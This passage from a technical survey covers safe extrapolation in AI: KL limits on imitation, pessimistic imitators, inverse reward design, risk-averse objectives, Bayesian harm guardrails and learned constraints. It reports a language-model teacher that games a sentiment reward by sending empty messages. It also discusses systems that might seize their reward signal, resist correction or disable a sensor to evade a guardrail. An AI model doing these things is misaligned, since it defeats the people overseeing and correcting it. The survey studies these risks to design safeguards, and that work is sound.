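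The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. This is alarming only if obtaining nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable system that could take control of its own reward signal and prevent people from correcting it. A tight enough limit on the total KL divergence would still exclude such a policy, but it might also exclude most useful improvements on the demonstrator.

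### A teacher that stopped talking

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to play a student in a conversation. A second system, with the same model as its base policy, played the teacher. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

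The researchers first tried the usual method of subtracting a fixed penalty for divergence. Either the teacher found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so large that the teacher never learned anything. They therefore built a hard limit on divergence into the network, set at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

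The teachers learned to send empty messages, to which the student tended to give empty replies that the scoring program rated as neutral, with a score of 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which let more replies fit into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, and further empty messages added almost none. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 88.7 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat teachers and 84.7 per cent with the 10-nat ones.

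When the conversation was longer but the total limit on divergence stayed the same, the teacher sent empty messages about as often under the lower limit and more often under the higher one. This happened even though a longer conversation reduces the average divergence per token, which might be expected to make the teacher behave more normally. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

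They also argue that the teachers had moved further from real conversations than from the base model. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 under the base model, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. This is a guess, since they did not search the training data, and web text may contain more blank messages than expected.

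The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which the base model assigns low probability, and then use it almost all the time, within a fairly strict limit. It does not confirm that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons other than being the best way to earn this reward. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

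### An imitator that withholds probability

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over hypotheses about the demonstrator, so it gives an action some probability if any hypothesis does. The proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the demonstrator for help.

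Suppose the rover is considering three kinds of operator and what each would do at a flooded street.

| Hypothesis | Probability of hypothesis | Drive through | Go round | Turn back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hurried operator | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Reckless operator | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Pessimistic imitator (lowest) | | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

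The ordinary imitator drives through the water 11 per cent of the time, and a system trained for reward could do so more often. The pessimistic imitator never drives through it, because one plausible operator never would. It goes round the water 30 per cent of the time, turns back 10 per cent of the time and asks for help the remaining 60 per cent.

The imitator ranks the hypotheses by probability and counts each one as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. All three operators stay when α is 0.05. Raising α to 0.2 removes the reckless operator, so the chance of going round rises to 70 per cent and the rover asks only 20 per cent of the time.

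If the true demonstrator has prior probability w, and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true demonstrator always remains among the plausible hypotheses. In that case the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. KL divergence gets larger as the base policy's probabilities get smaller, so a system within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator, and a KL limit works as well as it would with the real person as the base policy. But if w is one in a thousand and δ is 1 per cent, α must be below one in 100,000. With α that small, so many hypotheses may count as plausible that the system has to ask for help very often at first.

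Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, introduced this imitator for a setting that never resets, so one mistake can change everything that follows. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, there is an upper bound on how likely it becomes when the imitator acts. The probability that the imitator asks for help also tends to zero, because the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum over all time.

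Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary imitator excludes only actions it knows the demonstrator would never take, while a pessimistic imitator also excludes those the demonstrator might never take.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. One could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same important hypothesis. For example, if they all learned from the same demonstrations on dry streets that the operator always takes the shortest route, they could all make the same wrong prediction about a flood.

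### Pessimism about the world

An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), applies the same pessimism to hypotheses about the world. It describes an idealised agent that receives rewards and can ask a mentor to choose an action for it. The agent considers many models of how its actions affect its observations and rewards. At each step it keeps the most probable models, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold p, such as 95 per cent. It then looks for the policy whose lowest expected return across those models is highest.

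To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

The main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, such as the rover's first entry into deep water. With probability at least

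1 − (1 − p)/(c × w),

the agent never causes the event for the first time. Here w is the prior probability of the true model of the world. The number c compares it with an altered model, in which everything is the same until the event happens and all rewards are zero from then on.

The proof relies on the altered model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, so experience before then cannot rule it out. If p is high enough, the agent always includes the altered model among those it considers when planning for the worst case. In that model, causing the event makes the value zero, so the agent does something else or turns to the mentor. The theorem about KL limits also involves a hypothesis that no data could exclude, where it gave the system a way to do harm. Here, such a hypothesis prevents harm because the agent plans for the worst case instead of averaging.

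The designers do not need to have thought of the event, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect from the record of past actions, observations and rewards. The true model must also be among those the agent considers, and the true rewards must always exceed some positive minimum.

The necessary pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the agent must cover at least 99.99999 per cent of its probability to have a 99 per cent chance of never causing the event. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a long period first would help, because this can make the true model much more probable before the agent takes over. Complicated events have a smaller c and need still more pessimism, so no single setting protects against all of them. This limit is partly desirable, because every delivery is new under some description, and an agent that avoided all new events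 could not do anything by itself. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution, but their theorem does not automatically apply to those approximations. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor drives into deep water even once, that event has a precedent and the theorem no longer covers it.

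### When ordinary actions add up to an extraordinary plan

A demonstrator might take any single step of a plan but be unlikely to carry out the whole plan. Suppose three rovers each stop outside a fire station on 5 per cent of their trips, and the station's exit is blocked only when all three are there at once. If they act independently, the exit is blocked once in 8,000 trips. If each rover is instead a quantilizer with q = 0.05, and stopping there has the highest score, all three stop there every time and the exit is always blocked. This happens even though each rover stays within its limit of making any action at most twenty times as likely as before.

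One reply is to apply the limit to the combined plan. A quantilizer that chose the three stops together would block the exit at most 20 times in 8,000, or 0.25 per cent of the time. A limit on total KL divergence works similarly, because it covers the whole sequence of actions. But a single limit then has to cover every decision. Spread evenly over a thousand decisions, 3 nats comes to 0.003 nats each, which leaves little room to improve on the demonstrator unless the system uses most of the 3 nats on a few important choices.

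The theorem about unprecedented events seems to avoid this trade-off, since an event can be the completion of an entire plan, but it does not rule out the mentor taking the final step. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Eventually an observer would be 99 per cent sure that the coin was biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made all the choices. A very pessimistic agent is unlikely to take the step that first makes the observer this sure, so the mentor probably takes it, by flipping an ordinary head after the agent has built up an excess. This does no harm with coins, but a mentor who parks the last of three rovers outside the fire station could do real damage without noticing the other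 two.

### When an ordinary action meets a different situation

An action that is safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. The operator often reverses over the pavement early in the morning, but would never do so when children are leaving school. A rover limited only to actions the operator has taken could still do it at both times. The methods described above avoid this mistake by predicting what the demonstrator would do given everything recorded so far, including the time and what the cameras show. If the rover has never seen a street full of children, plausible hypotheses about the operator may predict different actions, in which case a pessimistic imitator will ask for help.

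This reply works only if the record contains whatever the demonstrator was responding to. Suppose the operator listens for trains before driving over a level crossing, but the rover has no microphone. In the record, the operator crosses nine times in ten and waits the other time, with nothing to explain the difference. All plausible hypotheses may then give crossing a probability of 90 per cent, so even a pessimistic imitator has little reason to ask the operator. The theorem about unprecedented events does not help either, because it defines an event by the recorded history and the next action, and these look the same whether or not a train is coming.

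Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor's earlier action can become unsafe when the world changes, even if the state looks the same. For example, a bridge may still look sound after the river has weakened it. A mentor who knew about the damage would stop using the bridge, but the rover would have to see the mentor stop or learn of the damage some other way.

### When the demonstrator is not good enough

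Relying on precedent also limits how much a system can achieve. If the operator finds a really good route only once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer needs q to be about 0.001 to find such routes reliably. The bound on the chance of entering flooded ground is then 0.1 per cent / 0.001 = 100 per cent, which gives no protection. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this the main problem with quantilizers. The base policy has to be both safe to sample from and good enough that a random choice from its top 1 per cent will probably solve the task.

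A system can still do better than its demonstrator within these limits. In the coin example, the mentor chooses heads half the time, and the agent earns more by choosing heads more often. People are inconsistent, and a machine that always acted as they do on their best days would be very useful. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method would probably not perform as well as possible, and aim instead for a system that is somewhat better than people and avoids catastrophe. That trade-off is reasonable for deliveries, where a slightly slower route does little harm, but harder to accept for medical research, where the best treatment may be one that no doctor would think of.

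A more serious limit is that this approach also permits the demonstrator's mistakes, and a quantilizer can make them up to 1/q times as frequent. Skill in familiar situations doesn't show what a person would do in unfamiliar ones. An operator with a perfect record on dry streets who has never seen a flood may misjudge the water's depth and drive in, and a rover that imitated this operator perfectly would do the same.

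## Safety as an acceptable outcome under every plausible objective

Safety can also be defined by what the demonstrator might want rather than what the demonstrator might do. These can differ, because an operator who has never seen a flood may well drive into one without wanting the parcel ruined. Under this definition, the system keeps every objective that plausibly fits the evidence and chooses a policy whose outcome would be acceptable whichever objective is correct.

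Let K be the set of plausible reward functions, V(π; R) the expected return of policy π under reward function R, and b(R) the lowest acceptable return if R is the true objective. The strict version of the standard requires

V(π; R) ≥ b(R) for every R in K.

A looser version allows exceptions if their total probability is small enough:

P(V(π; R) < b(R) | evidence) ≤ ε.

Suppose any delivery that scores at least −10 is acceptable. On the flooded map, the long route scores −7 whether water is harmless (reward function A), a nuisance (B) or ruinous (C), so it meets the strict version. The short route fails the strict version because it scores −102 under C, but it meets the looser version if C has a probability of 2 per cent and ε is 5 per cent.

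### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced with their story of Alice and the lava. It starts from a reward function that a designer has written down, and assumes only that this stated reward leads to good behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind. The method has five steps:

1. Work out how a robot would behave in the training setting if it followed the stated reward, and record the features φ of that behaviour, such as the average numbers of dirt and grass cells it crosses.
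2. Take a candidate for the true reward, in the form of a list of weights w, one for each feature. Under this candidate the behaviour scores w·φ, the weighted sum of the features.
3. Assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to high true scores, so that P(stated reward | w) = exp(c w·φ)/Z(w). The number c is larger for a more reliable designer, and Z(w) adds up exp(c w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written.
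4. Apply Bayes' rule to get a posterior over w.
5. In the new setting, draw samples from the posterior and choose a path that does well even under the least favourable sample.

If the training maps contain no lava, the robot can learn nothing about lava from the stated reward, just as the rover could learn nothing about floods from the operator's driving. This is true even if Alice assigned lava a number in that reward, because the number did not affect any behaviour she had in mind.

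Z(w) is hard to compute because it requires a separate plan for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other treats the robot's behaviour under the stated reward as c demonstrations by Alice and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them.

### Experiments with unseen lava

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the easiest version, the robot's sensors could recognise lava. A robot that followed the stated reward literally would drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design generally went round it.

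In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The training data could not establish which sensor mattered, so the cautious robot preferred a target that registered as the target on both.

The hardest versions had no category for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. In one version, the researchers fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The robot still avoided lava, because some rewards that fitted the training terrain equally well gave lava a low score. In the other version, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. All the methods did much worse in this version, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. Caution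 about objectives is therefore much less effective if an earlier processing step hides what is new about a situation.

The appendix to the paper compares two ways of planning for the worst case. The robot can look for the least favourable sampled objective for a whole path, or for each step separately. The second way is more pessimistic, since it can combine penalties that no single objective contains, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it much more reliable. They suggest this is because a limited set of samples may not include an objective that gives a low score to every dangerous terrain at once.

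### Four ways to choose a route

Planning for the worst case is only one way to use a posterior. Suppose the rover's posterior probabilities are 0.90 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.02 for C.

| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under the most probable objective | −4 | −7 | Short |
| Expected return | −6.28 | −7 | Short |
| Average over the worst 10 per cent | −26.8 | −7 | Long |
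| Worst case (maximin) | −102 | −7 | Long |

The expected return of the short route is 0.90 × −4 + 0.08 × −8 + 0.02 × −102 = −6.28. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C would be enough to give the long route the higher expected return.

Maximin chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across the candidates. It ignores their probabilities, so it would choose the same policy even if C had a probability of one in a million.

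The third rule uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return over the worst cases, up to a chosen total probability. For the short route, the worst 10 per cent consists of B and C, so the average is (0.08 × −8 + 0.02 × −102)/0.10 = −26.8. A related measure, value at risk, gives only the return at the edge of the tail. With a tail of 5 per cent, the short route's value at risk is −8 and would stay there even if the flood penalty under C were a million points, whereas CVaR would be much lower.

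Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the second and third rules. Their method, called BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With λ = 1 the system ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail. With a 10 per cent tail, the rover takes the short route only if λ is above about 0.965.

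Brown and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a factory machine that deteriorates over time. Replacing parts is expensive, while leaving them alone is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. The policy never replaces parts when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 it always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values greatly reduced the worst losses and lowered average return only slightly.

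BROIL can handle problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, once it has samples from the posterior. Getting them can be much harder, because the usual method solves a new planning problem for each candidate reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and unknown transition laws. Brown and colleagues state that their method "does not guarantee safety", since it protects only against uncertainty that the posterior contains.

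### Choosing a zero point and a scale

Comparisons between objectives depend on each objective's zero point. Adding 100 to every route's return under C would not change which route is best under C, but it would change how returns under C compare with those under A and B. The shift can therefore change which route maximin selects, but it does not affect the ranking by expected return, because it adds the same constant to every route's average.

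One remedy is to measure each return relative to a reference route, but the choice of reference can then decide the result:

| Reference | Worst case, short route | Worst case, long route | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original figures) | −102 | −7 | Long |
| Long route | −95 | 0 | Long |
| Short route | 0 | −3 | Short |

In the last row, the short route scores zero by definition. The long route scores 3 points less than the short route under A, so maximin rejects it, even though it scores 95 points more under C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same problem with two abstract actions. Of the reference points they tried, the average features of behaviour in the training setting worked best. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation, and note that their test maps usually offered a route similar to those in training.

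Measuring returns against a reference also changed the learner's behaviour in an experiment with BROIL. Brown and colleagues gave the learner one demonstration that avoided the red cells in a grid of red and white cells. The learner could not tell how bad red cells were, or whether to cross them from parts of the grid where the demonstrator had never been. Maximising the tail of the plain return sent it through a red cell, because white cells might also be bad and the short cut crossed fewer of them. When the researchers measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red completely.

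The choice of route also depends on how each candidate reward function is scaled. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the right multiplier can't be inferred from an optimal demonstrator's behaviour. A common convention is to rescale each candidate until the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. For the rover, this means dividing A by 5, B by 7 and C by 54. The average over the worst 10 per cent then becomes −1.29 for the short route and −1.40 for the long one, so the tail rule now selects the route through the water, because rescaling shrinks the disaster under C far more than the inconvenience under A. Keeping a dirt cell at −1 under every objective avoids this, but requires assuming that lost time matters equally whichever objective is correct.

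### Estimating how much a policy could lose

A posterior can also help to check a policy that already exists. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an upper limit on its loss, meaning its shortfall from the best policy under the demonstrator's true reward. They draw many reward functions from the posterior, calculate the policy's loss under each one, and sort the losses from smallest to largest. With N samples, the limit is the loss at position

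Nq + z√(Nq(1 − q)) − ½, rounded up.

Here q is the share of the posterior that the limit should cover, and z allows for sampling error. For 2,000 samples, 95 per cent coverage and 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.645 and the limit is the 1,916th loss.

The confidence level concerns only whether the computer drew enough samples. Coverage of 95 per cent leaves out the worst 5 per cent of the posterior, which may include the dangerous cases. The rover's short route loses 0 points under A, 1 under B and 95 under C, so the limit on the loss is about 1 point with 95 per cent coverage and 95 points with 99 per cent coverage.

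Brown and Niekum tested their method on 200 random grid worlds with unknown terrain costs. After a single demonstration, its upper limits on a policy's loss, set for 95 per cent coverage, averaged 0.94 and exceeded the true loss in 98 per cent of trials. An older formula gave a limit of 142.59, which is useless because no policy in these grids could lose more than 10 points. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

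A simulated driving experiment compared three policies using one demonstration of safe driving. One policy drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, another changed lanes at random, and the third deliberately hit other cars. The new method ranked them correctly. A simpler method, which compared how often each policy and the demonstrator were in each lane or in a collision, put the safe policy last because its choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration.

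The accuracy of the limits depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator. When a fifth of the demonstrated actions were random but the learner treated the demonstrator as nearly perfect, the calculated limit often fell below the true loss. Assuming a less reliable demonstrator restored accuracy but loosened the limit. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same kind of limit to decide which further demonstrations to request.

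### Finding objectives that training overlooks

These methods all need a set of candidate reward functions, but ordinary neural network training usually produces only one, with no indication that a very different one would have fitted the data equally well.

One way to find other plausible objectives is to train several models that all fit the data but have to differ from one another. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes two such methods, both for classifiers. A method by Teney and colleagues penalises models for responding to the same features of the input. Another, called DivDis, trains one network with several outputs and penalises overlap between their predictions on unlabelled examples from a new setting. For the rover, these examples could be photographs of artificial turf. One output might classify the turf as grass because it is slow to cross, while another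 might reject it because it is not alive.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun, the game in which an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end learned to go right and ignore coins elsewhere. Their program, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), observed 50 levels with the coin in new places but received no reward there. It compared these levels with the labelled training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent then maximised the average of the two. For another agent, a person chose the correct reward after looking at one picture representing each candidate.

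| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

Each figure comes from 50,000 levels. The standard agent did only slightly better than random jumping, which is consistent with it collecting coins by accident on the way. ACE is real progress on this measure, but even the best agent missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels.

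The paper claims that this solves the CoinRun problem. Most of its authors had a stake in the claim or worked with people who did, since Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were at Aligned AI, which owns ACE. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to check independently. The paper mentions one narrow outside check, in which an author of the 2022 goal misgeneralisation study by Langosco and colleagues agreed that the scoring method was reasonable. Fortune (2023) reported the result from the company's account, including the company's aim of eventually needing no examples from the new setting.

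That aim matters because ACE needed data showing the coin in new places before it could separate the two goals. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) argues that retraining on new data during use is essential. A rover could learn from pictures of floods in this way, but only if it had them before it encountered a flood.

Averaging two rewards is also not especially cautious. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and plan X scores 1 under one objective and 0.01 under the other, while plan Y scores 0.4 under both. X has the higher average, although it fails almost completely under the second objective. A more conservative mix adds the logarithms of the returns:

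log(R₁) + log(R₂).

This gives X about −4.6 and Y about −1.8, so Y ranks first. The mix also removes the problem of scale, since doubling one of the rewards adds the same amount to every plan's score. But the zero point still matters. If we add 1 to all four returns, X ranks first again, even though the ranking of the plans under each objective is unchanged.

### A limit on the probability of harm

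People may care more about avoiding one kind of harm than about the total return. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to put an upper limit on the probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is correct. A theory here can also include an interpretation of what counts as harm.

They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory. A majority vote may go wrong if that person is in the minority. But the highest probability of harm that any member gives is at least as high as the one given by the member who is right.

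Their main result applies this to the plausible set that the pessimistic imitator uses. As before, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory always stays in that set with probability at least 1 − δ. The reason is that the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior never increases, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. As long as the true theory is in the set, the following holds for every action:

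P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories.

A guardrail is a program that can use this limit to reject actions before the system takes them. Suppose the rover has three theories of flooded ground, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Under these theories, the chance that the short route destroys its motor is 0.1, 1 and 60 per cent respectively. A guardrail that allows a risk of up to 5 per cent would let the rover through if it used the average, which is about 1.4 per cent. It would stop the rover if it used the highest risk under any plausible theory, provided α was at most 0.02, so that the third theory counted as plausible. If the third theory's prior is 0.02, α would have to be below 0.001 for us to be 95 per cent sure that the guardrail would never drop that theory if it were true.

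Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the guardrail needs only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough. Also, a rover that enters a flood for the first time has probably left the distribution.

One experiment tested guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent had to learn which arms gave high rewards, but the machine exploded if a single reward was too high. The experiment ran 10,000 games of at most 25 turns for each setting. When α was close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. When α was close to one, the machine exploded often. At values in between, the results were similar to those of a guardrail that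 averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

This is weak support for using the method in practice, especially as the conditions were favourable. The true theory was always one of the 1,024 candidates, which began with equal probabilities. A 95 per cent guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

Even a correct limit on the risk of each action can permit a high total risk. In one comparison, the guardrail was given the true theory and allowed any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent, but explosions were still common. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

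The bound can give some protection against tampering with the evidence. Suppose the rover has a moisture sensor in its parcel box. "The parcel is wet" and "the sensor records that the parcel is wet" predict the same data as long as the sensor works, so a plausible set that is cautious enough contains both. If disabling the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so. Other problems remain open, including how to calculate the posterior for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

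### When the true objective is missing

Caution across a set of objectives protects the demonstrator only if the set contains the true objective or one close enough to it. If the rover considered only A and a variant that deducts 2 points for each flooded cell, the short route's worst score would be −6. Maximin would then select that route through the water, and the scores would give no sign of risk.

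A designer can leave the true objective out of the candidates without realising it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by the red, green and blue values of the terrain's colour. If every candidate reward is a weighted sum of those three numbers, probably none of them scores dirt, grass and lava all correctly. More samples from the posterior would not help, since all of them have the same form.

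A wrong model of the evidence can also make the learner overconfident. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers a learner that gets conflicting reward functions from two sources. For example, the operator's driving might suggest a penalty of 1 point for grass, while a written reward suggests 5. The standard calculation multiplies the two likelihoods and may settle confidently on 3, which neither source supports. The paper proposes using a broader distribution when sources conflict. This brings back some candidates that the standard calculation would have dismissed, but it cannot add an objective that nobody included among the candidates.

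### When caution rules out every action

Adding candidate objectives makes it less likely that the true one is missing, but also makes it harder to find an action that is acceptable under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car so cautious that it never joins a busy motorway. They suggest matching the level of caution to the stakes, since an unknown object on a road deserves more care than an unknown pattern on a carpet.

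Maximin does not always choose the action that looks safest. Suppose one of the seven cells on the rover's long route is gravel, which also never appeared in the demonstrations, and someone adds a fourth objective, D, under which gravel loses 1,000 points and water is harmless. The long route now has a worst case of −1,006, compared with −102 for the short one, so maximin selects the short route through the flood. If the rover could stay at the depot, the result would depend on the penalty for not delivering the parcel.

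Discarding objectives below some probability would fix this only if the threshold kept C and removed D. The demonstrations contained neither water nor gravel, so they provide no basis for separating the two. An engineer who knows that water, unlike gravel, destroys motors can supply the missing probabilities or simply forbid the rover to enter water.

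## Safety as keeping to constraints

On this definition, a system extrapolates safely if its behaviour stays within certain limits, whatever objective it pursues. For example, an engineer can forbid the rover to enter water without knowing what the operator wants from a delivery. As long as the rule holds, the rover won't drive into a flood, even if it has learned the wrong objective.

### Constrained decision processes

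The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds cost functions and thresholds to an ordinary Markov decision process. A cost function c(s, a) measures something unwanted. For instance, it might equal 1 whenever the rover enters a flooded cell and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected cost, J(π), adds up these costs the way expected return adds up rewards.

With several cost functions c₁, c₂ and so on, each has its own threshold ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

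Jⱼ(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every j.

Reward matters only for choosing among policies that meet all the limits. The authorised scope of a language model fits this pattern, where each action that nobody has permitted counts as 1 towards a limit of zero.

A threshold of zero on flooded cells rules out water altogether, because J is an average of numbers that are never negative and can be zero only if all of them are. With a discount factor of 1, a threshold of 0.01 lets the rover enter an average of one flooded cell per hundred deliveries.

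### How a constraint differs from a large penalty

Under reward function C, which deducts 50 points for each flooded cell, the short route scores 95 points less than the long one. If delivering an urgent parcel earns a bonus of 200 points and only the short route is fast enough, the rover will drive through the water. A constraint with a threshold of zero still keeps the rover out of the water.

The engineer could raise the penalty to a million points, which would outweigh any realistic bonus. But suppose every trip carries a one in 100,000 chance of encountering water unexpectedly. The penalty then lowers the average score per trip by 10 points, so the rover may not leave the depot for any delivery worth less than 10 points. A constraint lets the engineer specify the acceptable risk directly.

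When a limit allows an activity up to a point, it may be impossible to replace the limit with a penalty. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example that has one state and two actions. The actions could be the rover using one of two streets, where the residents of each accept at most half of its trips. The only policy that respects both limits is to choose between the streets at random with equal probability. A reward function makes that policy optimal only if it scores the streets equally, but then using one street every time is also optimal, and that breaks a limit.

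Sharing one penalty between tasks is harder still. The two streets need equal penalties on a task where they are equally good, but the second street needs a penalty 1 point higher on a task where it earns 1 point more. No single penalty meets both requirements, whereas the rule "at most half the trips on each street" works unchanged for either task.

Practical algorithms do use penalties, but they adjust them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a common procedure. The learner finds a good policy for the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ starts at zero. It then raises λ if the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below the limit. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of the policies it found. A mixture can use each street half the time even if each policy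 in it always uses a single street. Kim and colleagues point out that their method sets λ separately for each task, so the impossibility result for a shared penalty does not apply to it.

### Written and inferred constraints

People can write constraints down, as the engineer does with water. They can then inspect the written rule and test whether the rover has broken it. But people forget to write down what they take for granted. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot asked to make toast or clear the table. A friend doing the same job would know not to break the plates, so the owner may not think to tell the robot.

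Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such unstated limits from demonstrations. This is difficult because an action can be missing from the demonstrations for many reasons. The rover's operator might keep off a lawn because driving there is forbidden, because it is slower, or because the lawn is not on the route. Many methods therefore assume that the learner knows the task's reward. If a short cut would have earned more reward and the operator still avoided it, that is evidence of a rule against it.

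The demonstrations contain no such evidence about water, so a learner can only forbid it by default, or leave the question to a person.

### Certifying mixtures of safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues take the first option with a method called CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). It does not require knowledge of the demonstrators' rewards, which may all differ. For example, one driver may want to turn left and another right, as long as both observe the same limits.

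CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected features f(π), a list of the average amounts of various things that happen under it, discounted as usual. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, so that Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ·f(π) for some unknown weights φⱼ. Suppose demonstrators π₁ to πₖ all keep within the limits, and the features of a new policy are a weighted average of theirs, with weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Then

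Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ·f(π) = Σ wᵢ φⱼ·f(πᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

The new policy therefore keeps within every limit too, even though the limits are unknown. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the demonstrations.

Suppose the features are the average numbers of grass cells and pavement cells that the rover crosses per delivery. Three operators drive safely, with feature values (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1). Their convex hull is a triangle containing every point with at least 1 grass cell, at least 1 pavement cell and at most 5 cells in total. The point (2, 2) is the average of these three points, so CoCoRL certifies a policy with those values as safe.

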